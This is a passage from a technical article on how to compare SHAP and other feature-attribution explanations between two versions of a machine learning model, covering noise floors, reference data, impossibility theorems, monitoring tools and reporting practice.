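The same is true of Grad-CAM, which Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) used in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*. Grad-CAM combines a late layer's activation maps, weighted by their gradients, into a heatmap of the image. Park and colleagues compressed an image classifier by removing weights or by training a smaller network to imitate it, and also tested a training penalty that keeps the new heatmaps close to the old ones. They compared heatmaps before and after compression only for images that the networks classified correctly. A cosine similarity of 1 means two heatmaps have the same pattern. Predictive performance is mean average precision, which was 91.8 for the original network.

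| Compressed network | Performance | Heatmap similarity | Performance with penalty | Heatmap similarity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of weights removed | 87.4 | 0.79 | 90.0 | 0.92 |
| Half the channels | 83.8 | 0.71 | 86.4 | 0.86 |
| A quarter of the channels | 81.3 | 0.65 | 84.5 | 0.84 |
| An eighth of the channels | 76.9 | 0.56 | 80.9 | 0.84 |

Without the penalty, heatmap similarity and performance fell together, so the experiment does not show that compression distorts explanations without affecting predictions. It also does not contradict Lin and colleagues' inference that accurate compression should preserve attributions, because these compressed networks were clearly less accurate. But networks with similar performance can differ greatly in how much their explanations change. The smallest network with the penalty scored 80.9 on performance and 0.84 on heatmap similarity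 to the original, while the quarter-size network without it scored 81.3 and 0.65.

### Two studies from 2026

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness that earlier work had mostly varied together in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that perform about equally well. For each of five datasets, they trained three sets of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights in the first, only the order of the training data in the second and only the dropout pattern in the third. In a fourth set, they varied all three.

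The comparison included only networks whose accuracy was within a chosen margin of the best one, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Where two networks predicted the same class, their explanations were compared by the overlap between their most important features. The attributions came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP.

On the three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally led to the lowest overlap. It also tended to leave fewer networks near the best accuracy, and the labels from those networks often differed more. On the two image datasets, the source of randomness made less difference. Larger sets of equally good networks did not necessarily differ more in their labels or explanations. A team that wants stable explanations after retraining might therefore start by fixing the initial weights, at least for tabular data. Apicella and colleagues point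 out that networks can assign the same label with substantially different probabilities, but their comparison doesn't match the networks on probability.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, avoided the difficulty with labels by using models that predict a score, from 0 to 100, for how authentic people would find AI-generated images. They kept six pretrained image networks fixed and, for each one, trained only a small additional network that turned the pretrained network's features into a score. They repeated this training ten times per architecture.

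Scores from different training runs of the same architecture had correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. Among the better models, heatmaps were also mostly stable from run to run, partly because all ten runs shared the same image features. Heatmaps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the models predicted people's ratings about equally well.

More consistent scores did not always come with more consistent heatmaps. EfficientNetB3 had some of the most stable heatmaps, but the correlation between its scores was 0.84, lower than the 0.90 for DenseNet161. Scores can also be perfectly correlated without being equal, as when one model's score is ten points higher than another's on every image.

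### Which outputs the studies compared

The experiments differ in what the models had in common, and none of their similarity measures treats the baseline term separately.

| Study | What the models had in common | Attributions | Role of the baseline term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemmat and Fatemi | Nothing required; change in score measured | Occlusion | Hidden in the conservation error |
| *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* | Same label | SHAP, LIME | Left out of the rank correlation |
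| Watson and colleagues | Similar accuracy | SHAP, Integrated Gradients | Left out of the classifier's input |
| Black and colleagues | Similar accuracy | Gradients | None exists |
| Park and colleagues | Correct predictions | Mainly Grad-CAM | None exists for Grad-CAM |
| Apicella and colleagues | Similar accuracy and same label | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LRP | Left out of the feature overlap |
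| Re Depaolini and Hasson | Correlated scores within an architecture | Grad-CAM, LIME, pixel masking | Left out of the heatmap comparison |

Only *Delta-Audit* relates the size of the prediction change to the size of the attribution change case by case, and it uses a method that does not satisfy local accuracy. Plotting Σ|Δφ_i| against |Δf(x) − Δφ_0| for an exact method would directly test the identity's practical value. No case could fall below the diagonal, and a case's distance above it would show how much of the attribution change cancels out. Studies that use exact SHAP values already have nearly all the data for this plot, because the baseline term equals a case's score minus the sum of its attributions.

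## What does a change in attributions say about how the new version behaves?

Suppose an update raises one feature's attribution from 5 to 8 for the same case. If both explanations are exact and use the same reference and value function, the model's function must have changed somewhere. The model relies more on this feature only in a weak sense. The increase doesn't show that changing the feature would now change the output more, and an auditor who assumes so can be wrong even about whether the output would go up or down.

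### The function has changed somewhere

The change in a feature's Shapley value between versions equals its Shapley value for the difference function f_B − f_A, so two versions with identical outputs on all hybrid inputs have the same Shapley values. The change is at most twice the largest difference between the versions' outputs on hybrid inputs. If a feature's value rises by 3, the versions therefore differ by at least 1.5 on some hybrid input.

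With marginal values, the input on which the two versions differ may not resemble any real case, while with exact conditional values the versions must differ on cases from the data. A change in attributions does not show that the versions behave differently if the attributions come from path-dependent TreeSHAP or the change is no larger than the sampling error.

Unchanged attributions are much weaker evidence about how the new version behaves than changed ones. Suppose the reference inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and version B adds 10 to version A's output whenever the two features differ. At both reference inputs, the prediction, the baseline term and the marginal attributions stay the same, but at (1, −1) the output rises by 10 and each attribution by 5.

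A feature can have marginal SHAP values of zero even though it affects the model's output on real data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs an example, a function of two features for data that lie on a ring. The function's output on the ring varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point there. This happens because marginal SHAP also uses the function's values off the ring, which the researchers chose to cancel the effect.

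Bhattacharjee and colleagues then proved that the problem disappears on the extended support, which contains every combination of the values that the individual features take in the data. A feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the function does not depend on that feature there. They were studying when a feature can safely be dropped from a single model, but the theorem holds for any function, including f_B − f_A. If feature i has the same attribution in both versions at every point of the extended support, the difference between the versions does not depend on feature i there. The new version may still use other features differently. Shuffling each column of the data table separately produces samples from the extended support.

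### The model relies more on the feature

Whether a rise in a feature's attribution means that the model relies more on the feature depends on what "relies" means. The change in a Shapley value is a weighted average of the changes in the feature's steps in v, so if the value rises by 3, at least one step has risen by 3 or more. The model relies more on the feature in this weak sense, although other steps may have fallen. A negative attribution that rises from −2 to −1 has become smaller in size, so a rise can also mean that the feature now lowers the output less.

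Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show what a Shapley value contains. One can write any model as a constant plus a curve f_i for each feature, a term f_ij for each pair of features, and further terms for larger groups. The value function determines these terms. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φ_i = f_i + ½ Σ f_ij + ⅓ Σ f_ijk + …,

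where the sums run over the pairs, triples and larger groups that contain i. A rise in the attribution can come from the feature's own curve or from its interactions, and the attribution alone does not reveal which. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel, so a feature that appears in several of them may get an attribution of zero.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with two features that are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. Let the paper's model be version B, and let version A be ½ + ½·x2.

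| Input (x1, x2) | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

At (1, 1), both versions have a baseline term of 0.75 and attributions of 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. The explanations are identical even though the only feature that can change the prediction here is x2 in version A and x1 in version B. The attribution for x1 is 0 in version B because its step is +0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second, which average to 0.

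Létoffé and colleagues regard such results as a flaw in SHAP's value function and propose another, based on a logical definition of which features are enough to guarantee a prediction. One can also defend the original scores as a comparison of this case with the average over the reference, since version B's expected output does rise from 0.75 to 1.25 once we know that x2 = 1. But someone who used these scores to find out what could change this particular prediction would pick the wrong feature.

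Even when a new version relies on different features, the change in attributions may reveal little about why. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the most important feature by SHAP changes between retrained gradient-boosted models in 68% of 77 public datasets, and attributes this to collinearity, or strong correlation between features. For example, if income and the debt-to-income ratio are collinear, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt ratio first in the others. SHAP computes the correct values for each model, so the new ranking describes the new version. However, the ranking may only reflect which of two nearly interchangeable features the training algorithm happened to use, and the next retraining could reverse it.

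### The output now responds more to the feature

A model with one feature shows most clearly why this conclusion fails. Let version A be f_A(x) = x for x between 0 and 10, and explain its output at x = 5 with 0 as the only reference input. Local accuracy leaves no choice about the attribution, which has to be f(x) − φ_0 = 5 − 0 = 5. Consider three possible replacements:

- B1 has a dip around x = 5. Its output rises from 4 at x = 4 to 5.5 at x = 4.5, falls to 4.5 at x = 5.5 and rises to 6 at x = 6, in straight lines. Everywhere else it equals version A.
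- B2 has lower outputs near the reference. It rises in a straight line from −3 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2, and equals version A from there on.
- B3 has both changes.

| Model | Output at 0 (baseline term) | Output at 5 | Attribution | Output at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| B1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B2 | −3 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| B3 | −3 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 |

Replacing A with B1 leaves the explanation unchanged, but raising x by half a unit now lowers the output instead of raising it. Replacing A with B2 raises the attribution from 5 to 8, even though A and B2 give the same output for every x of 2 or more. B3 has the same attribution as B2, but its output moves in the opposite direction when x changes.

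With one feature, the attribution depends only on the outputs at x and at the reference, while the slope depends on the outputs right next to x. Bordt and von Luxburg likewise argue that, for models with many features, Shapley values are unrelated to the gradient because they depend on the coordinates of the explained input and not on its local neighbourhood.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this weakness affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. The best-known examples are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, and linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' attributions.

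The theorems treat the reading of an explanation as a hypothesis test. Suppose that we want to know whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. A test looks only at the attributions and answers "raises" with some probability, which may be 0 or 1. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models whose output rises, and its specificity is the corresponding minimum over all the models whose output falls. A weighted coin that comes up "raises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The main result is that no test based on the attributions can do better:

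sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Versions A and B1 show why. They have the same attribution, so any test returns "raises" with the same probability p for both. That result is right for A and wrong for B1, so the sensitivity is at most p and the specificity at most 1 − p. With several features, additive models can provide a similar pair. SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain each feature's curve in such a model separately, so a dip in any one curve has the same effect.

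Even an auditor who has studied version A completely cannot tell from the attribution's rise from 5 to 8 whether the new version is B2 or B3.

The result assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that bend as B1 does, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. It also assumes that the reference extends beyond the neighbourhood the question is about. If the reference input in the example were 4.5 instead of 0, the attribution would be 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B1, and its sign would show which way the output moves between 4.5 and 5.

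Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorems to two common uses of attributions besides describing local behaviour. One is recourse, which means advising people what to change to get a better decision. The other is detecting spurious features, on which a model should not depend. In their experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing at these tasks. The experiments matter because the main theorem concerns the worst case. A single pair like A and B1 is enough to prove it, however rarely training produces a model like B1. The paper also gives an average-case result, but any average depends on how likely one considers each model to be.

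The theorems do not cover conditional Shapley values, which the paper leaves to future work. The one-feature example still applies to them, because with one feature v has only two values, φ_0 and f(x), and these are the same in the marginal and conditional forms.

### Models whose attributions reveal more

Linear models escape the theorems because their slope is the same everywhere. The marginal attribution is β_i(x_i − μ_i), so with a shared reference the change in the coefficient is

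Δβ_i = Δφ_i / (x_i − μ_i),

provided that x_i differs from the reference average μ_i. The sign still needs care. If an applicant's income is 1 unit below average and the coefficient falls from 2 to 1, the attribution rises from −2 to −1. The attribution has gone up, and the output now responds less to income.

If the slope can change only slowly, a single attribution gives a rough estimate of the slope at x. With one feature and one reference input r, φ/(x − r) is the average slope between r and x. If the slope changes by at most c per unit of x, the slope at x differs from this average by at most c·|x − r|/2, because the points between r and x are on average |x − r|/2 away from x.

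In the example, the attributions of 5 and 8 correspond to average slopes of 1 and 1.6. If c is 0.1, the slope at x = 5 lies between 0.75 and 1.25 in the old version and between 1.35 and 1.85 in the new one, so the output responds more strongly than before. If c is 0.2, the ranges are 0.5 to 1.5 and 1.1 to 2.1. These overlap, so the attributions are no longer enough to determine whether the new version responds more strongly. B1 and B3 satisfy neither limit because their slopes jump.

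Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal Shapley values recover generalized additive models even when the features depend on one another. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues use additive models as counterexamples in their proof. The results are compatible because one attribution gives the height of a feature's curve at a single point, and finding a slope requires attributions at two or more points.

Attributions for many cases do show the shape of the model's curve. In B1, inputs of 4.5, 5 and 5.5 have attributions of 5.5, 5 and 4.5, which shows the dip. When Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on travel data, its Kernel SHAP values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve. If two additive versions share a reference, one can plot both sets of attributions against the feature's value and compare the slopes. If a model has interactions between features, the points scatter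 around the curve because each attribution also depends on the other features.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally what an explanation adds to a prediction. They take all the models in a class that give the same prediction at x, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this makes the set less complex, measured by its ability to fit random labels. By this standard, marginal SHAP values are informative for decision trees up to a fixed depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth or for additive models whose curves are unlimited-depth trees.

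The proof for deep trees uses a construction similar to the dip in B1. The SHAP values at x depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x. A deep tree can have leaves small enough to avoid all those points, so it can fit any finite set of other points without changing the explanation.

As Günther and colleagues outline it, the proof of the positive result for shallow trees uses only the sum of the SHAP values, which together with the prediction gives the average output. An auditor who has the baseline term already knows this average, so the proof does not establish that the auditor would learn anything more from the individual attributions.

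### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run both versions can measure the response without an explanation. To find out whether raising x from 5 to 5.5 has a larger effect than before, one needs four outputs:

[f_B(5.5) − f_B(5)] − [f_A(5.5) − f_A(5)].

For B1 this is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and for B2 it is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is concretely defined, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

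Checking whether any increase of up to one unit lowers the output takes more evaluations. In B1, two thirds of the possible increases do, so the chance that none of five random ones lowers the output is (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%. When several features change at once, the share p of possible changes that reveals the behaviour can easily be small. Because the chance that none of n random queries reveals it is (1 − p)^n, finding it can then take many queries. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed may also produce an input that never occurs, a weakness that direct queries share with marginal Shapley values.

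Loan applicants and other people affected by a decision usually cannot query the model. They receive only the prediction and perhaps an explanation. Günther and colleagues propose that developers supplement the explanation with further information, for example a guarantee that the model is simple or that explanations change little within a stated distance of the case. They prove that the second kind of guarantee makes gradient explanations informative for differentiable models with bounded slopes, for which the gradient alone is uninformative.

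## How should two versions be compared in practice?

A sound comparison changes the model and nothing else. It also measures how much the attributions vary when the model stays the same, because many explainers return slightly different numbers each time they run. The following procedure covers both requirements:

1. Choose one output for both versions: the same class on the same scale, such as the log-odds of default. Attributions on different scales have different units.
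2. Save the rows of the reference in a file and use that file for both versions, because a new reference can change the attributions of an unchanged model. If version B needs a new reference, explain it on the old one as well, to separate the model part of the change from the reference part.
3. Use the same value function and the same release of the explainer software. In practice, this means explaining version A again, since its stored explanation may come from an older release.
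4. Record both predictions and both baseline terms. Together they give Δf(x) − Δφ_0, the total change in the attributions, before anyone runs an explainer.
5. Run the explainer several times to find the noise floor. An attribution change smaller than this is no evidence of a change in the model.
6. Calculate Σ Δφ_i − [Δf(x) − Δφ_0]. For an exact method the result is zero apart from rounding, so any other value points to a mistake in the earlier steps.
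7. Explain the difference function f_B − f_A directly. This usually gives less noisy results than subtracting two separate explanations.
8. For each feature whose attribution changed by more than the noise floor, query both versions on hybrid inputs. The outputs show where the versions differ and whether such inputs could occur in reality.

### Settings that change unnoticed

The first three steps are harder than they look because explainer software makes some of these choices automatically. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), SHAP explains a classifier's log-odds and LIME explains its probability, so the paper never compares their values. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires every method in a comparison to explain the same function. It also sets the SHAP library's max_samples option to the full size of the reference.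 Otherwise, the library may silently replace a larger reference with 100 rows chosen at random without a fixed seed, so two versions explained with the same 1,000-row file could have different references. Since May 2026 the library has logged a message when it does this, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), but at a level that Python hides by default.

New releases of the SHAP library can also change the attributions. A March 2025 release corrected wrong SHAP values for missing data in some tree models. The May 2026 release corrected how the GPU tree explainer routes missing values through XGBoost trees. It also corrected an offset that had kept some multiclass explanations from adding up to the model's output. If a team explained version A before such a correction and version B after it, part of the difference between the explanations comes from the software. In March 2024 the library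 changed the format of explanations for models with several outputs from a list to an array. Old code that selects the second class by its position in the list would instead select the second case in the array.

For the sum check in step 6, the two predictions should come from the deployed models, not from the explainer's output. The check will then usually fail, as it should, if the explainer worked in log-odds but the prediction log contains probabilities. An error of the same size in both versions cancels out, so each version also needs its own check that φ_0 + Σ φ_i equals f(x).

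### How large is the noise?

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP explanations vary when the model and the case stay the same. They trained five types of model on four datasets and explained the predicted probabilities with Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP. For each trained model, they drew five reference sets of 100 training rows each, a size SHAP's tutorials often use, and compared all ten pairs of explanations for every test case.

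The FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, was generally the least stable model. The table gives its results with Kernel SHAP and randomly drawn references.

| Dataset | Features | Pairs with a different top feature | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

The same explanations hardly differed when measured by distance instead of rank. Almost no pair was further apart than the study's threshold, the typical distance between two random ways of dividing a total attribution of 0.4. Small changes can reorder attributions that are close together, so a comparison of two versions should report the changes in the attributions as well as the new ranking.

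Confident predictions did not guarantee stable explanations. The model gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, yet her or his explanation varied widely across five runs:

| Feature | Lowest attribution | Highest attribution | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.037 |
| Checking account | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Credit history | 0.005 | 0.047 | 0.042 |
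| Loan duration | 0.015 | 0.070 | 0.055 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.080 |

Suppose a bank explained this applicant once with each of two versions and found that the attribution of credit amount had risen by 0.05. Two runs on the same version could differ by more than that, so the rise would not be evidence that the model had changed. But this applicant is an extreme case. In the typical German credit case, three features were among the top three in at least four of the five runs. In Patel's experiment with a random forest, the typical noise floor was only 0.00036. The smallest change worth reporting depends on the model, the case and the feature, so a team has to measure it for its own setup.

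Five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the runs are independent, the next one falls outside the range of the previous R runs with probability 2/(R + 1), which is one in three after five runs and 5% after 39. But a single run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics card, so teams may have to measure the noise on a small sample of cases.

Much of this variation is avoidable. With ten features or fewer, Kernel SHAP evaluated every subset of features, so its results varied only because each run had a new reference. When Hwang and colleagues used the whole training set as the reference, the disagreement on the diabetes data almost disappeared. On the German credit data, 9% to 13% of pairs from the neural networks still had different top three features under most ways of choosing the reference. That dataset has 16 features and so 65,536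 subsets, of which Kernel SHAP sampled at most 1,024.

Saving the reference in a file removes the variation between references, but a different 100 rows might still have led to a different conclusion about the two versions. It is safer to repeat the comparison with several references, using each one for both versions. Larger references also help. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the reference from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. Summarizing the training data with cluster centres made the results much more stable. On the same dataset, however, these explanations were about three to eight times as far from those based on the full training data as explanations with randomly drawn references were.

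The study also retrained the models with new random seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new reference did. On the two large ones, a new reference changed them more, so drawing a new reference for each version is especially misleading there.

The study's own results failed the sum check for some neural networks. The sum φ_0 + Σ φ_i should equal the same prediction whichever reference is used, but it differed by up to 0.22 in probability between the runs with 100 reference rows and the separate runs with the full training set. Hwang and colleagues conclude that they cannot attribute the differences between those explanations to the reference alone.

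### Using the same random samples for both versions

Shared samples reduce the noise in a comparison because much of the sampling error is the same in both versions and cancels. Let version A be the product model x1·x2 and let version B be x1·x2 + 0.1·x1, explained at (1, 1) against the single reference input (0, 0). The exact attribution of x1 is 0.5 in version A and 0.6 in version B. An explainer that samples only one order of the features gives these results:

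| Sampled order | Attribution of x1 in A | Attribution of x1 in B |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 0 | 0.1 |
| x2 first | 1 | 1.1 |

Each result is wrong by 0.5, but if both versions use the same order, the difference between their results is always 0.1, which is correct. If each version draws its own order, the difference is correct only half the time and is otherwise 1.1 or −0.9.

In general, if the sampling errors in the two versions have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

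σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρ·σ_A·σ_B.

If each version's attribution estimate has a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.014 when the samples are independent. If sharing samples raises the correlation between the estimates to 0.98, this falls to 0.002. Sharing samples helps most when the two versions are similar, which is also when changes are hardest to detect.

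Giving both runs the same random seed does not always achieve this. According to Hwang and colleagues, Kernel SHAP's seed setting does not affect which subsets it samples when it cannot evaluate all of them. Writing a function that returns f_B(x) − f_A(x) and explaining it in a single run is more reliable, because both models then receive the same hybrid inputs. The resulting attributions estimate Δφ_i, and the baseline term is Δφ_0.

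Two software options can distort an explanation of the difference between two versions' outputs. Any log-odds conversion has to happen inside the function being explained, before the subtraction, because a difference between two probabilities can be negative and is not itself a probability. Kernel SHAP can also keep only a few features and set the attributions of the rest to zero. In an experiment with 278 features from heart recordings, it kept ten per explanation, and only about a third of the features kept in at least one of two runs were kept in both. A feature could therefore seem to enter or leave the model by chance, so this option should be switched off when comparing versions.

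When both versions are explained with the same samples, one can measure the noise floor by repeating the whole comparison with new samples and checking how much each Δφ_i varies. Explaining version A twice with the same samples doesn't measure the error, because the difference is always exactly zero.

Once a change exceeds this noise, a few queries show what kind of change it is. Let d be the difference function and v_d its value function. For feature i, two of the steps in the Shapley formula are

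v_d({i}) − v_d(∅) and v_d(all features) − v_d(all features except i).

The first is the effect of learning feature i before all the others, and the second is the effect of learning it last. In the example above, both are 0.1 for x1, because version B added a term that depends on x1 alone. If it had added the interaction x1·x2 instead, the two effects would be 0 and 1. Listing the hybrid inputs with the largest differences shows whether the versions disagree on plausible cases or only on combinations that never occur.

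### When is a stored explanation out of date?

Organizations that store an explanation with each decision may want to know whether it still holds after an update, without running the explainer again. Suppose a lender's model has ten features and the noise floor is 0.02 per feature. For one applicant, the new version changes the predicted probability of default only slightly:

| | Old version | New version | Change |
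|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Baseline term | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Sum of the attributions | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The ten attributions must fall by 0.25 in total, so at least one must fall by 0.025 or more. This exceeds the noise floor, so the stored explanation is out of date even though the prediction barely moved. The stored explanation describes an applicant with above-average risk, while the new version gives the same applicant a below-average risk.

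The lender can check every stored explanation this way with little computation, because the check requires only one baseline term per version and one prediction from the new version per applicant. The test follows from local accuracy, so it does not need tuning to a dataset, unlike the thresholds that Hemmat and Fatemi use to classify updates.

Now suppose that the baseline term rises by only 0.05, the same amount as the prediction. The adjusted change is zero and the test detects nothing. But the new version may have added

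0.05 + 0.15·(debt − income)

to the old output, where debt and income are standardized to an average of zero over the reference. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both, the bracket is zero and the prediction rises by 0.05. The average prediction also rises by 0.05. Yet the attribution of debt rises by 0.15 and that of income falls by 0.15, each more than seven times the noise floor.

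The lender has to recompute the attributions to find this out. Each attribution would change little if the versions differed by nearly the same amount on every hybrid input, but checking that with ten features and 100 reference rows takes about 102,400 outputs from each version, as many as calculating the Shapley values exactly.

The test can therefore show that a stored explanation is out of date, but not that it is still valid. Developers can safely reuse an explanation when they know exactly what changed. For example, if they only adjusted the intercept of a logistic regression, the stored log-odds attributions remain correct and only the baseline term needs updating.

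### What monitoring tools compare

Commercial monitoring tools mostly track changes in the data, not differences between two versions. Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor compares a model's attributions on its training data with those on live data, as AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains. It first combines the SHAP values of many cases into one score per feature. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* lists three ways to do this: the mean of the absolute values, the median, or the mean of the squares. The tool then ranks the features by these scores and compares the two rankings with a measure called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

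NDCG = [ Σ a(f'_i) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(f_i) / log₂(i + 1) ].

Here f_i is the feature in position i of the training ranking, f'_i is the feature in position i of the live ranking, and a is a feature's score in the training data. The result is 1 if the two rankings have the same order, and the tool raises an alert if the result falls below 0.90.

AWS illustrates this with a hypothetical college admissions model. In the training data, the scores are 0.70 for the SAT, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, the order is reversed, which gives an NDCG of 0.69 and triggers an alert. But if only the SAT and grades had changed places, the NDCG would have been 0.93 and there would have been no alert, even though the most important feature had changed.

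The formula uses only the order of the live scores, so the result stays at 1 even if every live attribution doubles. Mean absolute values also hide a change of sign. An alert does not identify the feature responsible, because the tool evaluates all the scores together, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*.

The calculation does not use the baseline term, φ_0. Amazon's documentation often uses the word "baseline", but to mean other things. A "SHAP baseline" is the reference dataset, as AWS's *ClarifyShapBaselineConfig* defines it, and a monitoring baseline is the stored result that the tool compares with live data.

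When a new version replaces the old one, there are two ways to continue monitoring, and both have a gap. If the team creates a new monitoring baseline, the tool compares version B with itself and never with version A. If the team keeps the old one, the comparison mixes the effects of the new model with those of any new reference. These can cancel. Suppose a linear model with one feature and no intercept doubles its weight from 2 to 4 while the reference average moves from 0 to 1. For a case with x = 2, the result is:

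| | Baseline term | Attribution | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, old reference | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Version B, old reference | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Version B, new reference | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The attribution is 4 before and after the update, so a tool that compares only attributions shows no change, even though the prediction has doubled. The middle row, or the baseline term alone, shows what happened. AWS's sample code makes this kind of mixture likely because it uses the average of the test dataset as the reference, so a new test dataset changes the reference.

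The tool also does not by default save the attributions of individual cases, which a later comparison of versions would need. Existing users can change this setting, but AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026 and does not plan to add features.

If the reference has changed, *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) can help explain the resulting change in the baseline term. It keeps the model fixed and attributes a change in the model's average prediction to changes in the proportions of different subgroups in the data. If the two datasets are the old and new references, the change in the average is the reference part of Δφ_0. In one example, a random forest's average predicted rate of malignant breast tumours was 25.3 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for those from that month. The method attributed most of the fall to a larger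 share of cases with low scores for "normal nucleoli", a feature of the cell nucleus.

### Comparing versions on their errors

Attributions of the output cannot show whether a new version is better. A larger contribution from debt to an applicant's predicted risk improves the prediction if the applicant defaults but worsens it if the applicant repays. When the true outcomes are known, one can instead explain each version's loss, a measure of its error on a single case. For a case with a positive outcome and a predicted probability p, a common choice is the log loss, −ln p. A positive attribution of the loss means that the feature increased the error.

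In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) trained boosted trees to predict deaths from US health survey data collected between 1999 and 2008, then tested the model on data from 2009 to 2014. In the surveys from 2011 onwards, they deliberately recorded body weight in pounds instead of kilograms. The output attributions for weight kept roughly the same shape as in the training data, so the error was easy to overlook. The loss attributions for weight were clearly too high among people who had died, but the error remained hard to see among survivors. The model associated a higher weight with a lower risk of death, so the wrong values made its correct predictions for survivors more confident.

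Chen and colleagues used one model on different data, but the method also works for two versions on the same data. Local accuracy applies to the loss as well as to the prediction. Suppose version A gave a probability of 0.80 that someone would die, version B gave 0.60, and the person died. The log loss rises from 0.22 with version A to 0.51 with version B, an increase of 0.29. If the average loss over the reference rises by 0.09, the loss attributions must rise by 0.20 in total, and the change in each feature's attribution shows which features account for the larger loss. The loss for each hybrid input must be computed with the true outcome of the explained case, so positive and negative cases have different baseline terms.

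### What to report

The July 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which they offer as a proposal and not as an established standard. It is written for one model at a time. Six of its items matter most for a comparison of versions, and each needs a small extension:

| Checklist item | What to add for two versions |
|---|---|
| Model and explained output | Identifiers of both models; the same class and scale |
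| Definition and grouping of features | Added, dropped and recoded features |
| Reference | The saved rows, and whether both versions used them |
| Value function | The same choice for both versions |
| Sampling design | Whether both versions used the same samples |
| Approximation error, seeds and uncertainty | The variation in each Δφ_i over repeated comparisons |

One of the survey's sample reports shows why these extensions matter. It describes the reference for a credit model as 1,000 samples from the "empirical training distribution" and states that TreeSHAP's calculation is exact, with no sampling error. But the 1,000 rows are themselves a sample, and after retraining on new data the same description would refer to a different distribution. The comparison is therefore repeatable only if the rows are saved.

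Sarpong and Commey also suggest an order for investigating why two methods disagree about a prediction. Researchers should first check that both methods explain the same output and features, then compare the value functions and references, and then measure the approximation error against a more thorough calculation. They should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. The same order works for two model versions explained with one method.

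A report on two versions also needs several items that the checklist does not contain:

- both predictions and both baseline terms for each case;
- the result of the sum check for each version and for the change between them;
- the release and settings of the explainer software;
- version B's attributions on the old reference, if the reference changed;
- for each feature with a reported change, the hybrid inputs on which the two versions differ most.
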